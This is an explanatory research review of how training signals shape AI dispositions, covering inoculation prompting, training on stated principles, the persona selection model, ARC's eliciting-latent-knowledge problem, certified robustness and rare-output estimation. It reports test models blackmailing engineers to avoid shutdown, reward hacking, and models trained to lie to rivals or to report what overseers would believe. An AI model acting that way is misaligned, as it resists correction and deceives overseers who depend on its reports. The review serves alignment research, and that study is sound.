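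Another check weakens the case for calling the result a "belief". Wu and colleagues measured how probable each reply was after the neutral request "Say something" and subtracted this from its score in the questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the change was apparently a general tendency to produce certain kinds of replies. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they didn't test whether the pattern persists through long conversations or contrary evidence.

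### Training on principles

The reactions carried unstated reasons, but developers can also state reasons openly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses Anthropic's finding that some models, in fictional ethical dilemmas, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, one model initially resorted to blackmail in 22% of tests. Training on good responses lowered this to 15%, while training on responses that included ethical deliberation lowered it to 3%.

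This is the reverse of the coding experiment, in which a model learned to hack from honest solutions because they included reasoning about tests. In both cases the reasoning adds text on which the loss is computed, so the better result here doesn't come from a different kind of signal.

A lower blackmail rate could also mean that the model had learned to recognize the test. Another dataset in the study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. There, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

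In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) introduced the principles at an earlier stage of training. After ordinary pretraining, they trained models to predict synthetic documents about a model spec, which is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. The synthetic documents included internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*. They then trained the models on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could still generalize to different values, depending on which spec the synthetic documents described.

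This result is especially informative because the last stage used the same loss on the same text. The documents had changed the weights that stage started from, and so changed what the model learned from the examples. The method also substantially reduced misbehavior in tests like the blackmail scenarios.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents did not inoculate them against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Whether training on documents about a behavior affects later training evidently depends on the setup.

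### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for most of these experiments in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters by predicting their words. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose words the chatbot produces. To predict the effect of training on answer y to prompt x, one should ask what sort of character would answer x with y.

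Marks and colleagues compare inoculation to casting a child as a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully. Similarly, writing insecure code is evidence of malice if nobody asked for it, but of following instructions if someone did.

Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to its being helpful. A malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time without being asked, and a helpful one does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of unrequested insecure code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability to about 34%. A second example raises it to about 96%. If the prompt requests insecure code and both characters would comply 90% of the time, the examples leave the probability at 1%.

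Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating is too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model continued the message with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the underlying pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Later training had therefore affected predictions outside the Assistant's own lines.

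They also don't rule out any of the views about what lies behind the character. At one extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. At the other is the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, that the network has its own alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. If the shoggoth view is right, training on reasons and reactions might improve the Assistant character without changing the network's goals.

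An intermediate possibility is that the network learns to switch between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate someone who knows and lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The answers would be the same, but in the second case no character would be lying, so a probe for lying might miss the switch. Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles which view is right.

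Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation requires only that the prompt make the training answers less surprising, so it doesn't depend on personas. Under both this explanation and the persona model, a relevant request should work better than an unrelated sentence. The persona model also explains why bad code leads to bad views on other subjects, but it doesn't as easily explain the result for "Never adopt any unexpected characters", an instruction that should make a Hitler persona less likely. A learned association with the wording explains that result more easily, though the association could still be what triggers the persona.

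### Whether the surrounding text makes a signal dispositional

Developers use these signals to shape the model's dispositions, choosing instructions and reasons for what they imply about why the model acts. The signals can also succeed in changing dispositions, since they change behavior in situations that the training text never mentions. But the loss is still a function of token probabilities, and its effect depends on associations the model learned in earlier training.

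Tan and colleagues tested this dependence. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capital letters when it was "You are Alice". Then they trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalized, under the prompt "You are Bob". The model learned the capitals but much less of the Spanish. The same prompt had no such effect on a model that hadn't first learned about Bob. "You are Alice" worked less well as an inoculation against capitals, so even a deliberately taught association may be too weak for inoculation to work well.

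In the behavioral selection model, such associations belong to the implicit prior. The developers in these experiments used that prior deliberately, which gave them some control over unobserved behavior without any new graded answers, much as the activation penalty did in the two-weight example. But the writer of an inoculation prompt has to know what the model associates with the prompt's words.

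Those implications can differ from what a person would expect. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced this effect, even though such tastes are not malicious.

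## Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

The researchers who trained models on new prompts or stated reasons could tell good answers from bad ones on the test questions. Developers may also want an AI system to answer questions that nobody can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

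### The guarded vault

An AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. If the predictor gets the video right when there is tampering, its activations must somehow represent the tampering, since the tampering determines what the camera shows.

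The developers train a second network, the reporter, to extract this information. It takes the predictor's activations and a question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and outputs an answer. They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the right answer and hope that it will also be honest in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the content of the activations that represent the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the activations that represent the video and the plan to work out what a person who saw both would believe, and outputs that.

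Suppose a reporter is asked whether the diamond is in the room, and the loss is 0 if its answer matches the human label and 1 otherwise.

| What happens | Truth | Label from a person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes (loss 0) | Yes (loss 0) |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No (loss 0) | No (loss 0) |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the camera and takes it | No | No | No (loss 0) | No (loss 0) |
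| A thief takes it after replacing the camera's signal undetectably | No | Yes | No (loss 1) | Yes (loss 0) |

If the developers train only on the first three cases, the two reporters have the same loss. If they add the fourth, the human simulator has the lower loss, because the label is wrong and only the human simulator matches it.

In the two-weight example, one more labeled input produced the right behavior on that input. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, one question with the other label could tell the policies apart. Here the developers may already have the decisive input, but they can't label it correctly however often they watch the video. With the wrong label, the signal would be tight but incorrect. So unobserved behavior includes answers on inputs that people can see but misjudge, and more grading by the same people wouldn't help with those.

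Even a few wrong labels can make training favor the human simulator. Suppose the developers add a penalty with weight λ, and the penalty is larger by P for the human simulator than for the direct translator. If people mislabel a fraction e of the training cases and the human simulator copies every mistake, the direct translator has the lower total loss only when λP > e. With λ = 0.1 and P = 0.01, that requires people to mislabel fewer than one case in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when people are sure it is wrong, and using an AI critic to point out mistakes people may have made. They worry more about the case where the labels are perfect and both reporters fit them equally well.

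### Better-informed people

One way to distinguish the two reporters is to get correct labels for harder cases. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video. If the operator exploited one of a hundred software flaws, someone watching might not think of that flaw and would mislabel the video, but the operator would know the correct label.

But a reporter could also match the operator's labels by simulating a more careful watcher who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would still fail if the system later tampered with the camera using a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more science, but then the reporter could simulate the better-informed people. The counterexample works as long as the predictor has learned something that even those people don't understand.

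### Five penalties

Christiano and colleagues conclude that the loss probably has to depend on more than the reporter's behavior. They consider five extra terms.

| Penalty on | What the term is computed from | Inputs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The reporter's weights | None |
| Computation time | The work the reporter does to answer | Labeled training questions |
| Use of later variables | The work it does when it must start from the predictor's earliest variables | Labeled training questions |
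| Fitting many predictors | Its answers when attached to other predictors, and the weights of those predictors | Videos that the predictors generate |
| Inconsistency | Its answers across many situations | Any situations, including ones that people can't label |

A penalty on complexity would favor the direct translator only if translation is simpler than simulating a human. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, but that model has a fixed size, while translation can become arbitrarily complicated as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The people in the example see only rough counts of live cells and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its size grows in proportion to the size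 of the patterns. The rules people use to predict the objects grow more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

Training could also penalize **computation time**. The human simulator has to reason from the video to a belief, while the direct translator may be able to reuse work the predictor has already done. However, if the training questions are fairly easy, the human simulator's reasoning takes a fixed amount of time, and a direct translator that must combine information from an enormous predictor could take longer. Christiano and colleagues consider this penalty more promising than the first, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

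**Later variables.** The predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the final video. ARC's proposal gives the reporter only the start of the recording, the plan and the random numbers from which the predictor derives everything else, and penalizes the time the reporter takes to answer. A reporter that needs the final video must compute every step that leads to it. But what people will believe is sometimes clear before what is true. Suppose a robber makes the camera show a safe diamond forever and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, a reporter can answer that the diamond is safe without computing whether the theft takes place. If this shortcut saves time in training, the penalty rewards it.

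The direct translator depends on what particular activations represent, so it works with few predictors. The human simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way, which suggests penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. Storing the description adds little to the reporter if it is short, and it can be short even for an enormous predictor, as when a few laws of physics govern a vast number of atoms.

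Answers that look reasonable individually can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the video will show a safe diamond only if the system stops a thief or tampers with the camera, and people give each a 1% chance. In a situation that looks ordinary to people, the chance of tampering is actually 49%, and the predictor represents this. The video then shows a safe diamond about half the time, but people's answers imply a chance of at most 2%.

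Whenever it does, the human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely, because people would. Overall it gives tampering and a safe diamond a 25% chance each, but it almost never reports both, whereas independent events with those chances would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives them chances of 49% and 1%, and reports both about 0.5% of the time, as independence predicts. People could penalize the human simulator for its odd correlation without knowing the truth about any single video.

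The counterexample is a human simulator that searches its own answers for such patterns and adjusts them. It would need information about where people's expectations are wrong, but a model much smaller than the predictor could supply it. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check may still work.

ARC also ran a contest for new proposals. *ELK prize results* discusses attempts to detect a human simulator by checking whether it helps predict people's answers. A reporter could defeat these attempts by containing a scrambled human simulator that doesn't help predict them.

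These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not that it probably would. ARC rejects a strategy if anyone can describe a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some strategy meets even this standard.

### What access to activations leaves open

In every proposal, the reporter gets its input from inside the predictor. The human simulator has access to the same information as the direct translator but uses a different part of it. A reward based on the human simulator's answers would count as a reward on internal states, but it would still favor plans that fool people because it would depend on the wrong activations.

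Ordinary probes have the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human labels reflect what people believe, so a probe trained on them can learn people's labeling choices instead of what the model represents. Activations may also add less than they seem to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined models that misjudged answers which a probe on their activations judged correctly. Most of the probe's advantage was already available from the models' output probabilities, and shifting the threshold between the two verdicts largely closed the gap. Beyond what shifting the threshold could fix, the activations improved a standard accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect, by only 0.008 to 0.076.

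In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about training that rewards answers according to an evaluator's best guess. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. An agent that outputs what the evaluator would believe is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalization of the human simulator.

The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that earns the most reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. The second covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If training has no bias between agents that do equally well on the training inputs, it may still produce the evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might label only programs that she can judge correctly. An agent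 that predicts whether code works and an agent that predicts her labels both get full reward, and their predictions differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for her to notice.

The second theorem depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Gradient descent is biased toward some agents over others, depending on the starting weights and the form of the loss, and ARC's penalties are attempts to bias it toward the right ones. The theorem rules out certainty from feedback on behavior alone, but it doesn't establish which agent training will usually produce. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the mismatch behind ARC's complexity counterexample.

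### Wrong answers for Bob

To measure what probes learn, researchers need questions whose answers they know but can withhold from training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition questions, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

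The researchers trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and always ranking them backwards gives 0. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between probes for Bob's wrong answers and probes for Alice's correct ones. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 and 0.87 for the two reference probes.

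Every correct label in Alice's prompts was also the answer the model was about to give, so the training loss couldn't distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for the model's output. Which one a probe learned often depended on its layer. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without extracting the truth. They recorded how probe scores varied across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question with an unusual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The models were small and had learned their errors during brief fine-tuning, so a model that had learned a false way of answering over long training might be harder to catch.

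### Two probes with perfect scores

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes the ambiguity exact with a prompt that states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe for one has the same labels, loss and weights as a probe for the other. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

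A Gemma model with 9 billion weights was trained with reinforcement learning and learned to lie to every rival in the test. A final-layer probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, an almost perfect inversion. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

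The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. That probe also had correct labels for conversations with rivals, but the vault's developers would have no correct labels for undetectable tampering. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may only have found a copy of the input.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments produced a real pair of probes like ARC's reporters. Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to deceive rivals, wording the instructions several ways. For one wording, the researcher compared a probe trained on that wording's ally conversations with a probe trained under a different wording. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, they scored 0.080 and 0.986.

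But a probe doesn't always learn the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained only on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth. The labels were as ambiguous as before, so the difference must have come from the trained models.

### From easy questions to hard ones

ARC's first strategy was to train on easy questions and hope that the training carried over to hard ones. The evidence that this works is mixed, even when researchers can check the answers to the hard questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that some earlier studies found training on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data, while another found that easy examples brought only minimal gains.

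Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested cases where something other than truth is prominent in the text. They compared methods that use no correct labels with probes trained on an easy labeled task, judging the sizes of numbers. The models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The effect of the character's agreement is more worrying because that agreement is close to what a human simulator would report.

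The researchers used the methods to judge the factual correctness of statements by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated. Almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Easy labels helped more in another test, spotting malicious computer commands, where nearly all the unlabeled training examples were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion weights, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 in a model with 8 billion weights.

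No method was reliable across all the tests, and combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, and their models answered without written reasoning. They warn that in real use nobody would have the correct answers, so a method could fail without anyone noticing until the failure caused serious harm.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a better result. Its method searches for a set of labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On one task where models far outperform people, human labels were only 60% accurate, and prompting a model with such labels failed to bring out its full ability. The method, which uses no human labels, did better. But it can find only concepts already prominent in the model. It failed when the researchers arbitrarily preferred poems that mentioned the sun, since nothing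 in the task indicated this preference.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead tells the model how good its evaluator is. The developers train the model with a range of evaluators, then in deployment ask for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in that range. A model that has learned how answers should change as evaluators improve might then report things that no evaluator in training could check. But a model that treats any better evaluator as if it were the best one seen in training would get the same training loss.

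## Losses computed from weights, and bounds over inputs never sampled

ARC's proposed complexity penalty would depend only on the reporter's weights, not on its answers. Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights in ordinary training, also depends only on weights. If its strength is λ, its gradient for a weight w is 2λw, so a step of size η on this penalty multiplies w by 1 − 2ηλ, whatever the training data.

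Weight decay does little to help developers shape dispositions, though, because it selects a solution regardless of which one the developers want. In the two-weight model, it made every run output about ½ on (1,0), but the developers wanted 0.

Even that ½ depended on the units. Suppose we measure x₁ on a different scale, so that the training input becomes (c,1) and the unobserved input (c,0). For a very small λ, training ends close to w₁ = c/(c² + 1) and w₂ = 1/(c² + 1), and the output on (c,0) is about c²/(c² + 1). This is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.9 for c = 3 and 0.1 for c = ⅓, although the feature and the label are the same in all three cases. With the penalty, the output depends more on whichever feature has larger numbers, because a smaller weight on that feature is enough to produce the same output.

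An ℓ₁ penalty, which penalizes the absolute values of the weights, doesn't even select a single pair of weights in the original model. The weights there lie between 0 and 1, so all pairs with the same sum have the same penalty and training loss.

### A box of inputs

A loss can also combine the weights with a description of the inputs that developers care about. This idea comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Adversarial training searches for such images and trains on the ones it finds, but the search can miss some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a standard attack failed to make the network misclassify, despite taking 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. An exhaustive search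 then found a change of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

Interval bound propagation replaces the single input with a box, which contains every input whose numbers all lie within given ranges. If the box has center μ and radius r, a layer with weights W and bias b maps it to a box with

center Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Take W = (2, −1), b = 0, μ = (1, 1) and r = (0.1, 0.1). The new center is 2 − 1 = 1 and the new radius is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The maximum occurs at the input (1.1, 0.9), where both changes push the output up. Between layers, networks usually apply a function that never decreases, such as replacing negative numbers with 0, and the computer simply applies it to both ends of each range.

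The resulting range always includes every possible output. It is exact for one layer but can be too wide for several. Suppose a layer makes two copies of a number between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but the method treats the copies as if they varied separately, so it returns the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

For a classifier, the final box gives a range for each class's score. Gowal and colleagues take the lowest score for the correct class and the highest score for every other class, and compute the cross-entropy of these worst-case scores. If the correct class scores between 0.7 and 1.3 and the only other class between 0.2 and 0.9, the worst-case scores are 0.7 and 0.9, which give a loss of about 0.80. The scores at the center of the box, 1.0 and 0.55, would give about 0.49. If the worst-case loss is below log 2 (about 0.69),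 the network provably classifies every point in the input box correctly.

A gradient step on this loss therefore acts on a bound that covers infinitely many inputs, without the network having to process any of them individually. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The worst-case scores might not be the network's output on any input, because there might be no single input that produces both extremes.

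The full training loss is

κ × ordinary cross-entropy + (1 − κ) × worst-case cross-entropy.

To keep training stable, Gowal and colleagues started with κ = 1 and a box of size zero, then gradually lowered κ to ½ and enlarged the box. The bounds are often very loose for an ordinary network, but training the network on them made them much tighter.

### The two-weight model with a box

Suppose the developers of the two-weight model know that x₁ shouldn't matter. They could require the output to stay within δ of 1 for every x₁ from 0 to 1, with x₂ fixed at 1. This box has center (½, 1) and radius (½, 0), so the output ranges from w₂ to w₁ + w₂. To meet the requirement, w₂ must be at least 1 − δ and w₁ + w₂ at most 1 + δ, so w₁ can be at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the output on (1,0) is at most 0.1, close to the desired 0, even though (1,0) lies outside the box.

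The bound also covers the second path, which defeated the activation penalty. With the extra term v₁x₁, the output ranges from w₂ to w₁ + v₁ + w₂, so w₁ + v₁ is at most 2δ. The developers don't need to know which part of the network carries the unwanted influence.

One extra labeled example would have the same effect here. A target of 1 on the input (0,1) also forces w₁ + v₁ to 0, because a linear function over a box reaches its extremes at the corners. But a 32 by 32 color image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a box around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to label. The network isn't linear either, so its worst output may occur somewhere between the corners.

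### Certified accuracy and its cost

Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given radius would alter the answer. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks using interval bounds and an adversarially trained teacher. The table compares the ordinary accuracy of these networks with the teacher's, in percent.

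| Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy of teacher | Ordinary accuracy of certified network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 |

The teachers resisted attacks fairly well, but their certified accuracy was close to zero. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and failed to prove robustness for any of them.

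Newer networks do slightly better in some cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 83.5% ordinary and 66.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius. Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Gowal and colleagues reached 32% certified accuracy in 2018, and the best comparable networks are still near 36%. A network designed so that its outputs can't change by more than its inputs reached 40%, but that design does much worse at the smaller radius. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods across the full trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy and found that recent advances were smaller than earlier papers suggested.

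Kaulen and colleagues also included an ℓ₁ penalty because it had helped certified training before. The formula |W|r suggests that it helps because smaller absolute weights produce smaller boxes. A penalty can therefore support a useful loss even when minimizing the penalty alone would serve no useful purpose.

The best current methods train on a mix of interval bounds and attacks found by search, not on a strict bound, and a separate verifier supplies the proof after training. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, interval bounds alone gave 56% certified accuracy, 9 points less than the method of Melis and colleagues. Sampled inputs therefore still contribute much to the behavior that the verifier proves.

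Melis and colleagues found that training a student to match a robust teacher's outputs only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images did not preserve the teacher's robustness. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on ordinary images, but its accuracy under a standard set of attacks at the smaller radius was 31%, compared with the teacher's 72%. Matching the teacher on both clean and attacked images preserved its robustness.

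### How far this is from language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are hard to bound. The 2026 verification competition included two image transformers with two or three layers, which classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers had kept them small and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The competition's text benchmark is even less like a chatbot, because the verifier examines only a small classifier with 128 hidden units. The classifier's input is a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence.

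*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the exponentials and divisions in transformers, which an exact linear solver can't represent. Researchers instead use bounds that may fail to prove a true claim. A verifier can also run out of time. Even for the small image classifiers listed by Ladner and colleagues, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

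Text creates another problem because words don't change continuously into one another. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) puts a box around the numbers that represent each token. Most points in the box correspond to no actual text, and a paraphrase may lie far outside it. The method computes exact bounds only for a small linear model. Even for that model, changing each number by up to 0.001 could move the output up or down by about as much as the model's typical margin for detecting toxic text.

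### Outputs too rare to sample

A second line of research replaces the guarantee with an estimate of probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider a model M, a distribution D over inputs and a test C that equals 1 if an output is bad. They want to estimate

the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D,

when it is too small to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves once in a billion inputs, a million samples will almost certainly contain no example. The model could still misbehave in deployment, where it may process far more inputs or inputs of a different kind. Wu and Hilton worked at ARC, and one of their motives was to detect a model that behaves well only in training.

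They tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. The bad event was that the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. They used eight distributions of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and up to 256 target tokens for each. Each target token had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities with about 4 billion samples, but allowed each method only about 65,000.

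Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each occurrence is weighted by 1/1,000. One method changes the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

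The other two methods extrapolate from activations without needing to find an input that causes the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. Suppose the event requires two activations to be high, one in each part, and each is high on one input in 1,000. In 10,000 samples, each is high about ten times, but they are probably never high together. Combining the parts gives 100 million pairs, and about 10 × 10 = 100 of them have both activations high. The estimate is one in a million, which is correct if the activations are independent.

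Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores (lower is better).

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
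| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, where the hash is a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

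### Training on the estimate

If the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, developers can add it to the loss and train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on bad inputs the method has found. With activation extrapolation, training could make an event less likely even if nobody has ever produced it. Wu and Hilton proposed this but did not try it.

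ARC's follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), describes a method tested on very small networks. It passes a distribution through the network, much as interval bound propagation passes a box. At each layer, it uses the weights to compute approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations, without running any inputs. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. It was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error stayed under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

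The researchers then used such an estimate as a training loss. A student network with layers of 8 units learned to imitate a random teacher with layers of 16, without any sampled inputs. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights and training makes the weights less random. They think extending the method to trained networks may require information about how training produced the weights.

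Lowering a valid upper bound far enough guarantees good behavior, but training could lower an estimate by making its assumptions false. In the example with two activations, suppose training makes each high on only one input in 2,000, but both on the same inputs. The estimate from pairing falls from one in a million to one in 4 million, while the true probability rises to one in 2,000. Quadratic Logit Decomposition removes simple correlations like this one before pairing samples, but subtler dependence can remain.

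*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found signs of this weakness even without training on the estimate. On Wu and Hilton's test, Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, and importance sampling often returned exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

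Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages. It might break a probability of one in a million into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. It searches over activations instead of text, and relies on a fitted model of which activations are typical. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it erred toward overestimating.

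Other recent work concerns longer outputs and larger models, but mostly measures rare behavior without training against it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), for instance, uses a small test set with no especially dangerous queries to predict how often such queries will occur in deployment. An exception is *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which trains a model on bad outputs found by a deliberate search, so the method still depends on finding them. In a toy test with two-token outputs, standard reinforcement learning quickly made swear words rare but then almost stopped improving because it seldom sampled them. The new method reduced their total probability much further, with about the same average reward.

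### Whether a bound is still a loss on outputs

A bound is still a statement about outputs, as a defender of the objection can point out. Interval bound propagation limits a network's scores on images, and a low-probability estimate concerns how often a model would output a certain token. But nobody has observed those outputs. Training records the bound, which may not equal the network's output on any input.

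The outputs are observable only in that somebody could compute any one of them. If that is enough, "observable" includes behavior that nobody has observed, and the claim that every training signal is a loss on observables is compatible with the claim that some signals act on dispositions.

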